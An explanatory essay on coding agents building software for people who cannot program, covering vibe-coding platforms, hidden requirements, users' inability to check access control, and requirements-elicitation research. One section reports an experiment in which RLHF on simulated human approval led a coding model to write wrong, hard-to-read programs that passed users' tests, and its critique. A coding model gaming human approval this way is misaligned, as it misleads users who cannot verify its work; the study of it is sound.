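# How coding agents should serve users who cannot specify or evaluate software

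## Commissioning software without being able to program

A coding agent is a language model that writes, runs and changes software through tools, over many steps, at a user's request. Programmers were the first to use these agents, to speed up work they could have done themselves. People who can neither write nor read code now use them too, and ask for whole applications, such as an online shop, a stock list for a warehouse or a booking page for a clinic. These non-programmers, who may be experts in their own trades, describe what they want in ordinary language and get back a working program. This is like commissioning a house from someone who is both architect and builder, possibly with no independent inspection.

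*Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su, 2026) traces the wish to make software without being a programmer back to COBOL, an early programming language whose designers wanted an English-language system for people who did not program for a living. Language models made this practical, and in February 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, named the practice "vibe coding". In his version, the user will "forget that the code even exists" and works only by describing the software in ordinary language and running it to see what it does. Some people now use the term for any programming with AI help, including by developers who read and correct what the model writes. Karpathy's narrower sense is the relevant one for non-programmers, because they have no choice but to ignore the code.

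### From a request to a running application

Suppose a physiotherapist with a small practice opens an app-building platform and writes, "Make me a site where patients can book appointments and see their past ones."

The agent receives this sentence and standing instructions from the company that runs the platform. It then works in a loop. The model produces an instruction, such as one to create a file with certain contents. The harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and checks, carries out the instruction and returns the result, which the model uses to produce the next instruction. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes chatbots, which generate responses, from agents, which can use external tools, inspect files, run commands and create or change things.

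For the booking site, the agent might begin by choosing a programming framework and setting up a database with one table for patients and another for appointments. It writes a log-in page, a calendar and a list of past visits. It runs the program, reads the error messages and changes the code, repeating this until the pages load. It also decides how long an appointment lasts, whether patients can cancel, and what the program checks before it shows anyone a record, none of which the physiotherapist mentioned.

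A user who cannot program sees very little of the code. On Lovable, one of the largest platforms for building applications with AI, the screen shows a chat panel on the left and a live preview of the application on the right, according to the software firm TechAhead. If she types that a calendar should be bigger, it grows in the preview. These platforms also supply the infrastructure she would otherwise have to find and connect herself. SiliconANGLE's *Vibe coding startup Replit closes $400M round at $9B valuation* (2026) reports that Replit, a competitor, generates the code and provides the cloud infrastructure that runs it. Lovable has offered built-in hosting, databases, storage and log-in since September 2025, according to the investment-research firm Sacra. She can therefore publish a site without any technical person working on it.

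Even the choice of model can be hidden from the user. Forlini (2026) reported in *Replit taps OpenAI's low-cost Luna model for new 'Free Mode'* that Replit's paying subscribers now start by default on GPT-5.6 Luna, a small, cheap OpenAI model, and that the agent switches to another model when it determines that the task requires one. The agent therefore also decides whether a booking site that holds patient records requires a different model.

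### How many people build this way

Nobody seems to have a good count of the non-programmers. Platforms publish totals for all their users, including professional developers and people who signed up once and left. Replit reports more than 60 million users worldwide, according to AllMind's *Replit eröffnet erste internationale Niederlassung in London*, a summary of a company press release from September 2026. Base44 had 10 million users by August 2026, according to Sacra's *Base44*. Its owner, Wix (2025), had reported just over 2 million the previous November.

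Where companies do report a share, non-programmers appear to be the majority of users. Lovable's *A first look at the build economy* (2026) reports that 80% of the platform's builders describe their roles as non-technical, and that nearly two-thirds work outside the technology industry, in fields such as education, retail and healthcare. Thorgeirsson and colleagues cite a claim by Replit's chief executive that 75% of its users never write a line of code. Both companies have a commercial interest in showing that non-programmers use their products, and a founder in a "non-technical role" may have programmed for years. The general trend is easier to believe than the exact percentages, because non-programmers are also taking up OpenAI's Codex, an agent that began with developers. *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that Codex had more than 5 million weekly users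 in June 2026. Knowledge workers outside software development made up about a fifth of them, and their number was growing more than three times as fast as that of other users. They mostly make reports, spreadsheets and presentations, but they also build small tools that used to need an engineer.

All About Cookies' *Vibe Coding Statistics* reports a May 2026 poll of 1,000 US adults in which 57% had heard of vibe coding and 13% had tried it. If that 13% held for all US adults, it would be about 35 million people. But Base44 sponsored the poll, and the respondents came from Prolific, an online panel of people paid to take part in studies, so the true figure is probably lower. The 13% also includes people who can program. A Zapier survey from the same month, which the broadcaster KEYT carried, covered 818 US workers who had used AI coding tools to build a working tool for their job. A third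 of them had no technical background. Tens of millions of people worldwide have probably tried building software this way, but how many continue is unknown.

The amount of software being made is a little clearer. Lovable's *We just raised $400M in Series C funding* (2026) counts more than 60 million projects since the platform's launch in November 2024. Verna (2026), Lovable's head of growth, writes in *How did Lovable grow so fast?* that users were starting 1.2 million new projects each week by November 2026. Redwerk's *Vibe Coding Report 2026* rightly objects to treating projects as applications, because the count includes duplicate attempts and experiments that users abandoned within the hour.

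*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) is a better guide to what reaches the public. It covers 9,041 open-source applications that Claude Code or Lovable had written almost entirely. Of the 8,695 web applications among them, 984, or about 11%, were live on the internet. If the same share of Lovable's new projects went live, the total would be more than 130,000 every week. That estimate is probably too high, because the study excluded trivial projects and some of the makers may have been capable programmers. Still, Verna reports over a billion visits a month to applications built with Lovable. Most of those visitors presumably had no part in the building, and some, like the physiotherapist's patients, hand over their details to a program that its owner cannot read.

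### What the request leaves out

A requirement is something the finished software must do or a property it must have. The physiotherapist stated two requirements, that patients can book appointments and that they can see their past ones.

Her request is underspecified, meaning that several materially different programs would satisfy it as worded. One of them is a site where a visitor types in any name and reads that person's appointments. Such a site would let patients see their past appointments, but it would violate a hidden requirement, one that the user never states but the software needs. The site must keep each patient's records from other patients. She left this out because it seemed too obvious to mention.

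A program has to behave in some way even where its user left a point undecided, and the agent's choice of that behavior is a default. Leaving a feature out is also a default, so an agent cannot stay neutral on an open requirement by doing nothing. If a clinic's booking site has no cancel button, for example, its rule is that patients must cancel by telephone.

### Saying it and checking it

The physiotherapist who wants a good booking site cannot specify everything that matters, and she cannot tell from the result whether the agent took care of it. These are separate problems rather than a single lack of expertise, because either can occur without the other.

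In All About Cookies' *Lovable Review 2026*, the reviewer's first build had no password reset on the log-in screen because the reviewer had not thought to request one and the agent had not added it. Anyone who went through the finished application with some care could notice the omission, and one more prompt could fix it. By contrast, an owner who writes "keep my patients' data private" has said exactly what she needs but cannot tell whether the agent has done it.

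People can check much of what they build by running it. Thorgeirsson and colleagues note that a page in a visual application can take a person a long time to make, but its behaviour and design are visible and easy to judge. The physiotherapist can check the calendar this way, but not access control, the rules that decide who may see or change which data. When the physiotherapist logs in as an invented patient and finds that patient's appointments, the screen looks the same whether the program verified who was asking or would have shown the list to anybody.

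Deng and colleagues found a case very close to hers, in which a healthcare provider's live application exposed a large volume of customer information through broken access control. Its preview presumably looked fine. Of the 200 live applications they audited, 91% had at least one vulnerability.

Better questions at the start can therefore solve only part of the problem. Even if an agent drew every requirement out of the physiotherapist, she still could not confirm that the program met them. Platform companies have noticed this. In September 2026, Lovable bought a company called Sutro to make the workings of software understandable to the people who build with it.

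### Sorting the open questions

Six matters that the physiotherapist's sentence leaves open are enough to show how differently such questions behave.

| Open matter | Programs that would all fit her sentence | Who has the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Patients cancel at any time; until the day before; only by telephone | The owner |
| Reminders | None; an e-mail; a text message, which costs money | The owner |
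| Double bookings | The site gives one slot to two patients; the site refuses the second | A competent developer |
| Access to records | Anyone can look; any logged-in patient can look; only the patient and the practice can | A competent developer, for the most part |
| Storage of health data | Any server the platform offers; only a server and provider that privacy law permits | The law, and someone who knows it |
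| Colours | Blue; green; anything legible | It hardly matters |

Only the owner can decide about cancellation and reminders. She knows things that technical skill can't reveal, such as whether this practice charges for a missed session and whether its patients, many of them perhaps elderly, would read an e-mail.

The owner does not know the right way to handle double bookings, access to records or the storage of health data, and she may not realize that these need handling. For example, two patients might both see that ten o'clock is free and press the button within the same second. If the program first checks that the slot is empty and then writes the booking, both checks can succeed before either booking exists, and two people turn up at ten. The owner would never run into this fault while testing the site alone. The usual fix is a database rule that rejects a second booking for the same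 therapist and time. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation also sets stricter conditions for health data than for a name and telephone number, and these bind her even if she has never heard of them.

Colours hardly matter. If she dislikes the blue, she will see it at once and can change it with a sentence.

The groups are less separate than the table shows. Patients must not be able to read each other's records, but the owner decides whether the receptionist may read treatment notes, so one line in the table holds two different kinds of question. A practice with two treatment rooms, or with a Tuesday back-pain class for eight, needs to book several patients into the same slot, and an agent that blocked this as a mistake would break the site. Even colour matters when a patient with poor eyesight cannot read the text. An agent that sorts questions by topic ("security is mine,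 business rules are hers") will therefore sometimes be wrong. It has to consider who could know the answer to each question.

### What an agent can do about an open question

The agent has six options, and it can combine them.

The agent can ask the user questions. Replit's Missions, a product for teams that coordinates many agents, does this during setup. Given the goal of winning ten paying enterprise customers, it asks whether paid pilots count towards the ten (Replit, 2026). The physiotherapist could just as easily answer a question about her cancellation rule, but she couldn't answer one about database permissions.

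A coding agent can make an assumption and tell the user about it. For example, it can tell her that patients can cancel until 24 hours before the appointment, and that she only needs to reply if this is wrong. This takes less of her time than answering a question, as long as she reads the message.

The live preview makes it easy for an agent to build something and show it to the user. Few approaches work better for colours or the layout of the calendar, because people often find out what they want by seeing what they do not want. Showing the user a preview does not help with anything that does not appear on the screen.

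The agent can also settle a question without raising it with the owner. Few owners need to discuss what happens when two patients try to book the same slot in the same second, so the agent can add a database rule that allows one patient per slot. But the owner then won't know the rule exists, and when she starts the back-pain class, the site will turn away everyone after the first patient.

A coding agent can warn the user, for example that her practice should not enter real patients' data until someone has settled where it may lawfully be kept. She must still decide what to do, which requires her to judge a risk she may not understand.

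The agent can also decline to publish the site. The preview keeps working with invented patients, but the site gets no public address until strangers can't access the records. Of the six options, this one interferes most with what she asked for. But unlike a warning, it protects her patients even if she reads nothing the agent writes, and the agent can still do it when it can't fix the problem silently.

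Commercial platforms already mix these responses. Lovable says its platform handles, flags or fixes some security problems and leaves the rest to the user.

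## What non-programmers can specify and judge

When a platform leaves decisions to its users, it relies on them to describe what they need and to notice when they didn't get it. Researchers have tested both abilities mostly on computer science students, who can read code. The direct evidence about people who cannot program comes from two small surveys of office staff, a third of the respondents in a larger survey, and one case study.

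### Describing the software

A professor of primary school studies wrote a specification for an app in Romanian, had Google AI Studio build it, tested the result and got its bugs corrected. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026), which she co-wrote, presents this as proof that non-programmers can get the apps they need without expert help, even though the tool still makes significant mistakes. The case proves this for one non-programmer, but she also teaches digital skills and has plenty of practice with AI tools, so she is probably well above average for a non-programmer.

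Thorgeirsson and colleagues studied which skills make people good at directing a coding agent. They gave 100 university students in Zurich a chat box and a live preview, and hid the code. The students explored small working applications, such as a meal planner, and then had to get an AI agent to reproduce them or add features. A grader gave the results an average score of 0.45 out of 1. Students who did better on a computer science test built better applications (a correlation of 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect match), and so did students who wrote better essays (0.29). When the researchers controlled for general reasoning ability, the correlations fell to 0.28 for computer science and 0.19 for writing. The correlation for writing was then too weak to distinguish from chance in a group of this size.

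Knowing computer science helped even though nobody could see any code. Thorgeirsson and colleagues suggest that computing courses teach people to break a problem into parts, or give them useful words for their prompts. Better prompts went with better applications (correlation 0.48). The physiotherapist lacks this knowledge, so she may be at some disadvantage even when there is no code to read.

How much she would lose by lacking it is unknown. Every student had completed an introductory computing course and had used language models for programming, so the comparison was between people with more training and people with less, and included no one without any. The students also had a finished application in front of them and only had to describe it, whereas she has to realize for herself that patients will want to cancel. Working out what the software needs to do may be the hardest part of commissioning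 it.

Non-programmers also seem to tell the agent less. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 people who vibe code: 54 non-developers, 54 novices and 54 professional developers. Respondents rated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), whether they give the AI detailed context, such as data, examples or files. The median answer was 3 among non-developers and 4 in both other groups. Non-developers were also more likely to let the AI generate most or all of the code with little intervention, though both differences were modest.

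### Finding faults in an explanation

In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) tested ten people who were much more like the physiotherapist. The participants worked in marketing, sales or business development and used marketing data at least monthly. All had degrees, and none had professional experience in programming or data science.

Each participant reviewed eight analyses of 27 weeks of sales and marketing data from an invented television company. The language model Llama 3.1 had written and run the code for each analysis, then described its methods and results in ordinary language. Participants saw the explanation but not the code, and Virk and Liu had corrected the explanation wherever it misdescribed the code. Every analysis had at least one flaw. Participants also saw a highlighted warning that the AI often made mistakes, some of them hard to notice.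 They earned $8, and the three who did best got another $6.

The ten participants still caught no flaw consistently, and some flaws that could lead to a bad business decision went unnoticed by everyone. Half noticed that the AI had tried only $1,000 when asked about the best price between $800 and $1,200. Most overlooked that an explanation of sudden sales peaks left out the time of year, a basic consideration in marketing. All ten accepted a plan for maximizing sales that left out the option of spending more than in the past on things like advertising.

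A lack of technical knowledge can't fully explain this. Of the 79 flaws that participants reported, 72% involved technical content, so they could criticize the statistics at least sometimes. They also missed problems in their own field. Some of their objections were wrong, such as one manager's view that more data should go to testing a model than to training it.

Participants flagged things the AI had done wrong more often than things it had left out. For example, when the task was to add variables that would help predict sales, nobody pointed out the missing ones. This is probably because people notice a missing step only if they already know it should be there. That makes hidden requirements hard to catch, since the agent's explanation may omit them just as the request did. A physiotherapist who reads "patients log in and see their appointments" has little reason to ask what the program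 checks before it sends a record.

Virk and Liu thought people might have missed so much because the AI's decisions were buried in paragraphs, or because readers could not imagine what else the AI might have done. They therefore ran a second survey with 18 new participants. This time, all the explanations had clearly separated steps, and half of the ones each person saw also listed two alternatives for each step.

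With clear steps, eight of nine readers noticed the easiest flaw to catch, that the AI had tested only one price, compared with five of ten before. The steps made no substantial difference to how often readers caught any other flaw. Only four of the nine readers who saw alternatives caught the single price, perhaps because the extra technical text distracted them. Yet on four of the eight tasks, readers who saw alternatives found the most flaws by a large margin, and those flaws were not directly related to the alternatives. Virk and Liu suggest that alternatives may get people to think harder in general. That is plausible, but with nine readers per version, the result could easily be noise.

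These participants were real non-programmers, but they judged written explanations and could not run anything, whereas the physiotherapist can click around her site. Llama 3.1 is also an old model, and a current one would make fewer mistakes, but there is less reason to think people have become better at spotting those that remain.

### Knowing about the risks and checking for them

Warning non-programmers may not be enough, because their problem does not seem to be simply that they trust AI too much. The marketing staff had a warning on every task, and Fawzy and colleagues found no significant difference between non-developers and professionals in how much they trusted code they did not fully understand. The two groups also gave similar answers to all six statements about code quality. The median non-developer agreed that AI-generated code is often fragile and that it looks correct but hides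 deeper problems. These answers show only a general awareness, since the survey did not cover specific dangers such as one patient reading another's records.

Non-developers and professionals differed more in their habits than in their opinions, but not by much. They differed on only two of seven statements about checking and debugging. Non-developers were more likely to ask the AI again instead of debugging an error themselves. They were also more likely to give up on debugging because they could not understand the code, with a median answer of 4, compared with 2 among professionals. When asked separately how often they check AI-generated code before using it, about 45% of professionals said "always", and the only people who said "never" were non-developers.

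The groups gave similar answers about testing or reviewing code carefully, but they may not have meant the same thing. A careful professional can read the code that controls who can see what in an application, while an equally careful non-programmer can only click through more pages.

The differences in debugging and checking disappeared when Fawzy and colleagues accounted for how long people had been vibe coding, how many hours a week they spent on it, and how much they coded without AI. That does not help the physiotherapist much, because only the last of the three was associated with more frequent checking, and she does not code without AI.

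The survey's non-developers probably included people with some programming ability, since only 46% of them said they never coded except by vibe coding. Of the 96 respondents who could be matched to a screening survey four weeks earlier, 26% had put themselves in a different experience group then. All the answers are self-reported, and people may overstate how much they check.

Even people with far more training than non-programmers are more confident directing an agent than checking its work. *Is This Code Mine?* (Pinto, Freitas and Ribeiro, 2026) surveyed 33 students, most of them close to graduation, who had just spent a week building applications with coding agents. While 61% believed they could write instructions that would get the result they wanted, only 36% believed they could assess whether the code was correct. Most (58%) said they could not explain any part of the code to a colleague.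 One student wrote, "if it was working, I simply accepted it, without analyzing the code itself".

The assignment asked for 100,000 lines of code in a week, which discouraged students from reading it. Still, 64% of them had worked in software development, mostly as interns. If they doubt their ability to check an agent's code, someone who cannot read code is unlikely to do better.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested what people understood instead of asking them. In the study, 54 computer science students built a web-based variant of tic-tac-toe. Some used an agent that edited the code directly. The others used a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent users finished faster and met more requirements, but scored much lower on questions about their own code. When everyone then had to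 add features without the agent, the agent users did little better than the others.

Among the agent users, students with weaker backgrounds produced games as accurate as those of stronger students, but they understood less of the code. A good application therefore no longer shows that its maker knows how it works. These students averaged more than five years of coding experience, so they could have read the code. Two of them said they felt no need to review the agent's changes because they could see the website in the preview.

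### Why "it runs" is weak evidence

Running an application can mislead its owner even about what appears on the screen, because a program can display a message confirming an action it has not performed. *FlowCheck* (Vir, Chilton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop where a customer enters a promotional code and the page displays "Discount applied!", but the total stays the same.

Researchers had Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and Lovable each build four small applications, then change them in three further steps. They wrote down in advance what each application should do and checked the results by hand. They found 23 distinct failures, with at least one in every application and from every system.

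Some of these failures appear only if the user happens to take a particular action, such as reloading the page. All three image galleries stored a visitor's favourites by their position on the page, so reloading could turn them into different pictures. Lovable's scheduling application for a workshop lost its whole schedule when the user reloaded the page.

Other failures broke things that had worked before. The scheduling application was supposed to limit each speaker to one slot. When a later request allowed several speakers in the same slot, all three systems dropped the original rule. Similarly, when the physiotherapist asks for eight places in her Tuesday back-pain class, the change could also allow one therapist to be booked in two rooms at ten o'clock. Even if she had tested for this in the first week, she would have to think to test it again.

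Researchers with a list of expectations found these failures. A non-programmer without such a list would presumably find fewer. All of the failures in the study were also visible to users in principle, unlike a missing access rule.

### Why a satisfied user is weak evidence

Economists call something a credence good if the buyer cannot judge its quality even after using it. Car repair is a common example, because a driver whose car runs again can't tell whether it needed the new part. The title of a 2006 paper by Dulleck and Kerschbamer, *On doctors, mechanics, and computer specialists*, extends the idea to computer services (cited in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, 2026).

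A booking site is only partly a credence good. Its owner will find out within weeks whether the reminders arrive, but she may never find out whether strangers can read her patients' records. Her satisfaction is therefore good evidence that the reminders work, but almost no evidence that the records are private.

Customers who cannot judge quality can do little to enforce it. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) uses a standard model of such markets, in which self-interested experts compete for customers. The model predicts a total market income of 12 units when no rule binds the experts, and 24 when they are liable for solving the customer's problem, even though they still overcharge. The increase comes from the liability rule, since customers are no better at judging the work when it applies.

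Participants in the studies of AI users were also sometimes satisfied when they had little reason to be. Some of the marketing staff found nothing wrong with flawed analyses and said they were happy with them. In the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, agent users recognized that they understood their code less well but still preferred to work with the agent.

This becomes a bigger problem if a company trains a model on people's approval. The best-known experiment on this is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. In a pilot study, people often judged programs by trying a few simple tests, so the researchers simulated human approval by rewarding a small coding model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for a problem.

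Ten students with Python experience then judged programs the model wrote before and after the training. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The training barely made the programs more correct, but the students accepted 47.9% of the wrong ones, up from 29.6% before. The trained model's code was harder to read, and its wrong programs could pass every test the students wrote. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for correct programs, people accepted its wrong programs far less often.

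This result is now mostly of historical interest, because the model was far weaker than current coding agents and later work casts doubt on the size of the effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined a companion experiment in which the model answered questions about long stories. The training code had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, and the reward model, which scored the answers, was not given the stories. With these problems fixed and a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the signs of misleading behaviour disappeared.

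Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests with human judges or rerun the programming experiment. But they point out that the experiment cut off about a third of its problems and limited the length of the answers, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead people, but doubt that the original experiments show how strong that incentive is in practice.

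Their criticism is reassuring about training in which the judges have the information they need, but non-programmers lack that information. A physiotherapist who rates her new booking site sees the pages but not the code, like a judge who sees the answer but not the story. When Chandna and colleagues cut the stories again, for both the reward model and the model in training, accuracy stayed close to chance. A coding agent would probably learn just as little about getting access control right from the ratings of people who cannot see it.

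## How analysts and language models draw out requirements

The physiotherapist cannot judge the code of her booking site, but she knows a lot about what the site should do. Requirements elicitation is the work of finding out what people need from a system. Software analysts were doing it for customers who could not program long before language models arrived. Nuseibeh and Easterbrook, in *Requirements Engineering* (2000), explain that the field prefers the word "elicitation" to "capture" because "capture" suggests that requirements already exist and can be collected just by asking the right questions.

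### Why people cannot simply state their needs

Much of what an expert knows is tacit knowledge, which she does not pass on to the analyst. Nuseibeh and Easterbrook point out that experts often cannot reach this knowledge by introspection, so their answers may not match what they actually do. *Unknown knowns*, the summary of a panel discussion on requirements, gives four reasons a customer may leave something out: she keeps it back on purpose, does not see that it is worth mentioning, cannot put it into words, or does not realize that she knows it. "Is there anything else?" is a poor question in all four cases because it leaves her to decide what is worth mentioning.

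For *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi (2016) simulated 34 interviews in which one of the three played the analyst and asked 18 people about software they would like to have. Eleven were experts in fields such as art history, medicine and agronomy, and seven were software engineers. The art historian wanted a system to help attribute paintings to artists. He knew that many of the pictures it would need existed only on paper, but he did not think this relevant. The analyst had assumed the archives were digital and learned otherwise after asking which file format they used.

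Sometimes neither side has the knowledge. Another customer discussed the functions and safety of a smart lift with the analyst, and neither of them thought of certification. Researchers call this an "unknown unknown". An "unknown known" is something the customer knows but does not pass on. Ferrari and colleagues assume for simplicity that the relevant information comes from the customer, but with a coding agent it often comes from the agent, as with the privacy rules for health data.

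Other needs arise only after the interview. A new system changes the work it supports, and Nuseibeh and Easterbrook note that it may also change the needs it was meant to satisfy. For example, once patients can book at midnight, the physiotherapist may find her Mondays full of people she would have steered towards a quieter day if they had phoned. People also rarely ask for things they do not know software can do. If the physiotherapist has never seen a waiting list that offers a cancelled slot to the next patient, she will probably not request one.

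Even the purpose of the software can be unsettled. One of Ferrari's customers, a physician, wanted a program to identify skin diseases from symptoms, because general practitioners were sending too many patients to dermatologists. Later he complained that general practitioners often prescribed an antihistamine when the patient needed an antibiotic. When the analyst pointed out that this was a different problem, the physician hesitated for ten seconds, then said his main aim was to help general practitioners recognize when a condition could be severe. A developer working from his first explanation would have built software for the wrong goal.

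### Confusion as a clue

The analyst in these interviews marked 232 remarks as ambiguous. Ferrari and colleagues found that asking about ambiguity often brought out something the customer had left unsaid, though they had expected ambiguity to be an obstacle. In the interviews with domain experts, 61% of the ambiguous remarks led to unstated knowledge about the expert's field, and another 15% led to an unstated requirement. The researchers offer these figures as an illustration of their idea, not proof of it, because they conducted the interviews and classified the remarks themselves.

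Misunderstandings are dangerous when they cause no confusion. A mother who wanted an automatic baby swing said that it should be able to change its movement. She meant the direction, but the analyst thought she meant the speed, and because that made sense to him, he didn't ask. He noticed only because she later described choosing sequences of movements, which didn't fit what he had understood. Language models can find a sensible reading of almost any sentence, so they are probably prone to this error. If an agent reads the physiotherapist's phrase "see their past appointments" as a list of dates, it will have no reason to ask whether she also meant the exercises she set each time.

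### The analyst's techniques

Most elicitation starts with an interview. The analyst first establishes the problem the system should solve, its boundaries and who else it will affect, such as a receptionist, and then works towards the details. *Requirements Elicitation* (Zowghi and Coulin, 2005) distinguishes structured interviews, which follow a prepared list of questions, from unstructured ones, which run like a conversation. Structured interviews are thorough, but someone has to know the right questions beforehand. Unstructured interviews can reach matters that nobody foresaw, but may dwell on one topic and miss another entirely. Many analysts combine the two.

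A scenario makes the conversation concrete. The analyst chooses one occasion on which someone would use the system, goes through it step by step, and asks at each step what could go differently. Booking an appointment might take five steps, for instance, and at the third the patient may discover that no suitable time is free. The list of things that can go wrong is often the most useful result, because customers tend to describe the normal case. (The same list can later serve for testing.)

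Asking "why" helps an analyst find the purpose behind a requested feature. One of Ferrari's customers wanted to know how long he would have to wait for a bus, and also where the bus was. The analyst could not see why he also needed the location. The customer explained that he wanted to know whether the bus was far away or stuck in traffic, because in heavy traffic he would travel another way. Once the analyst knows the purpose, he can ask "how" to find features that serve it, which might include a traffic warning the customer never mentioned. Zowghi and Coulin warn that a mistake about a high-level goal affects everything derived from it.

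Analysts can observe work instead of relying on what people say about it. They watch without interfering, or learn the job from an experienced worker and do it for a while. This catches small, frequent steps that people take for granted and leave out even when they describe their work aloud as they do it. But observation is expensive, and people behave differently when they know someone is watching. A coding agent in a chat window cannot watch a receptionist work. The nearest substitute is probably another of Zowghi and Coulin's techniques, which is to study existing documents, such as a blank intake form or a page of the appointment book with the names removed.

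Analysts also build throwaway prototypes. They make a rough version from the first few requirements, let people try it, write down the objections, and then discard it and build the real system. Prototypes help most when customers do not know what solutions exist. Zowghi and Coulin warn that users can become attached to a prototype and resist alternatives. The danger is greater on an app-building platform, where the live preview is both the prototype and the product and nobody plans to discard it.

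In *Requirements Elicitation*, Sutcliffe and Sawyer (2013) rate these techniques by what they can uncover. Open-ended interview questions can bring out knowledge that the customer has not thought to share, and observation and scenarios can reveal it by chance. Prototypes have only "limited potential" for this and for finding unknown unknowns, the things neither side knows, for which Sutcliffe and Sawyer see "no silver bullet". Their view of prototypes seems right, because a prototype mostly gets reactions to what its designer already thought of.

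### An interview with the physiotherapist

Suppose the coding agent asks the physiotherapist how long her appointments last. She says twenty minutes, which is true of most of them, and the agent divides her day into twenty-minute slots.

Now suppose the agent asks her to describe the last booking she took by telephone. She says that a patient called Mr Novak rang. She asked whether it was his shoulder again, he said it was his knee this time, and she gave him Thursday at three. The question about his shoulder doesn't seem necessary for a booking, so the agent asks why she asked it. She explains that a new problem needs a full assessment, which takes forty minutes.

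Mr Novak has been coming for years, so his appointment doesn't fit the obvious rule that new patients get forty minutes and existing patients get twenty. The agent restates the rule as it now understands it, that anyone with a new problem gets forty minutes, including existing patients, and asks whether this is right. She confirms it and adds that patients who return after an operation also need forty minutes, even if she has treated the same joint before.

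The site must therefore ask patients what they are coming for before it shows them free times. The physiotherapist would not have volunteered this requirement, because she follows the rule on the telephone without noticing it. She would not have spotted it in the preview either, because a calendar of twenty-minute slots looks fine until a patient with a new complaint turns up and the rest of the morning runs late.

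### Which techniques work, and how interviewers go wrong

*Effectiveness of Requirements Elicitation Techniques* (Davis, Dieste and colleagues, 2006) reviewed empirical studies and found that interviews, preferably structured ones, appeared to be among the most effective techniques. Several methods that textbooks recommend, such as having customers sort cards, rank items or think aloud, tended to do worse. This ranking is rough, because a larger review, *Systematic review and aggregation of empirical studies on elicitation techniques* (Dieste and Juristo, 2011), identified 564 publications but could not apply meta-analysis, the usual statistical method for pooling results.

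Davis and colleagues also found that the analyst's experience did not appear to matter. Zowghi and Coulin, however, write that interview results vary greatly with the interviewer's skill. Both could be true if years on the job do little to improve that skill, and Bano's studies of beginners give this some support. *Learning from mistakes* (Bano, Zowghi and colleagues, 2018) lists the most common mistakes made by 110 students, in 28 groups, who practised elicitation through role-play. Bano and colleagues (2019) found that students struggled most with wording questions, asking all the necessary ones and ordering the interview, and that they did not improve over three interviews.

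Shen, Singhal and Breaux (2025), in *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation*, collected 28 interviewer mistakes from 14 publications. Some concern the start or end of an interview, such as failing to build rapport or to finish with a summary. Others concern individual questions, and the table lists ten of these with examples from the physiotherapist's case.

| Mistake | How it might happen |
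|---|---|
| Accepting a hidden assumption | She says that patients will log in, and nobody asks whether they all have an e-mail address |
| Letting an unclear word pass | She wants "regulars" to book first, and nobody asks who counts as one |
| Letting a contradiction pass | She wants to end telephone bookings, then says her oldest patients will always ring |
| Ignoring alternatives | She asks for text-message reminders, and nobody mentions e-mail |
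| Asking a technical question | "Do you need row-level security?" |
| Asking the customer for the solution | "How should the calendar prevent clashes?" |
| Asking about several requirements at once | "Who can log in, what can they see, and how do they pay?" |
| Asking a vague question | "How should the site treat patients?" |
| Asking a question that would fit any project | "What are your goals?" |
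| Asking the wrong person | The receptionist has to say how long the practice must keep its records |

Trained interviewers often make these mistakes. Shen and colleagues had four students, each with at least two years of full-time experience in software, interview people about how they find flats, restaurants, hiking trails and clinics. An analyst then checked 30 of their questions against 14 types of mistake, and judged that the interviewer had failed to look for alternatives in all 30 and that 27 were vague enough to have several meanings. The standard may be too strict, since nearly every question failed it, but the results also leave a language model plenty of room to do better.

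### When a model conducts the interview

In 2013 Sutcliffe and Sawyer expected an automated requirements analyst to be a long way off, because it would need too much knowledge of the customer's field. Language models have removed much of that obstacle, since their training text covers salons, clinics and ski resorts.

In *LLMREI*, Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang (2025) had the language model GPT-4o conduct 33 interviews by text chat. The participants, mostly computer science students in their twenties, each read a description, then played the owner of either a hair and nail salon or a ski resort with three locations. In 16 interviews, the model had only a three-sentence instruction to ask about everything the owner had in mind, one question at a time. In the other 17, it had a long instruction with a five-step interview guide.

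The researchers had listed 8 requirements for the salon and 12 for the resort. With the short instruction, the model brought out 61% of these fully and another 13% partly. The long instruction did no better on this measure, though reviewers saw slightly fewer mistakes in the interviews that used it. The long instruction also made the model less responsive. About 43% of its questions built on the owner's answers or added new ideas, compared with about 60% under the short instruction.

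Korn and colleagues conclude that the model made about as many mistakes as human interviewers. However, the human interviewers were students whose 18 interviews came from an earlier study, and the comparison covered only mistakes, not how many requirements a human would have found. The participants playing salon owners had also just read about their needs on a sheet of paper, so the model had to draw out information that was fresh in their minds rather than a real owner's years of habits, which a sheet would not describe.

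Some of the model's behaviour would worry a real customer. It once quoted a price for the project without any basis, and when an owner seemed short of time or interest, it ended the interview quickly, sometimes without a summary. When an owner could not describe how a customer would make a booking, the model wrote a scenario for her. This is helpful, but an owner who has no idea how the booking should work may simply accept the model's version.

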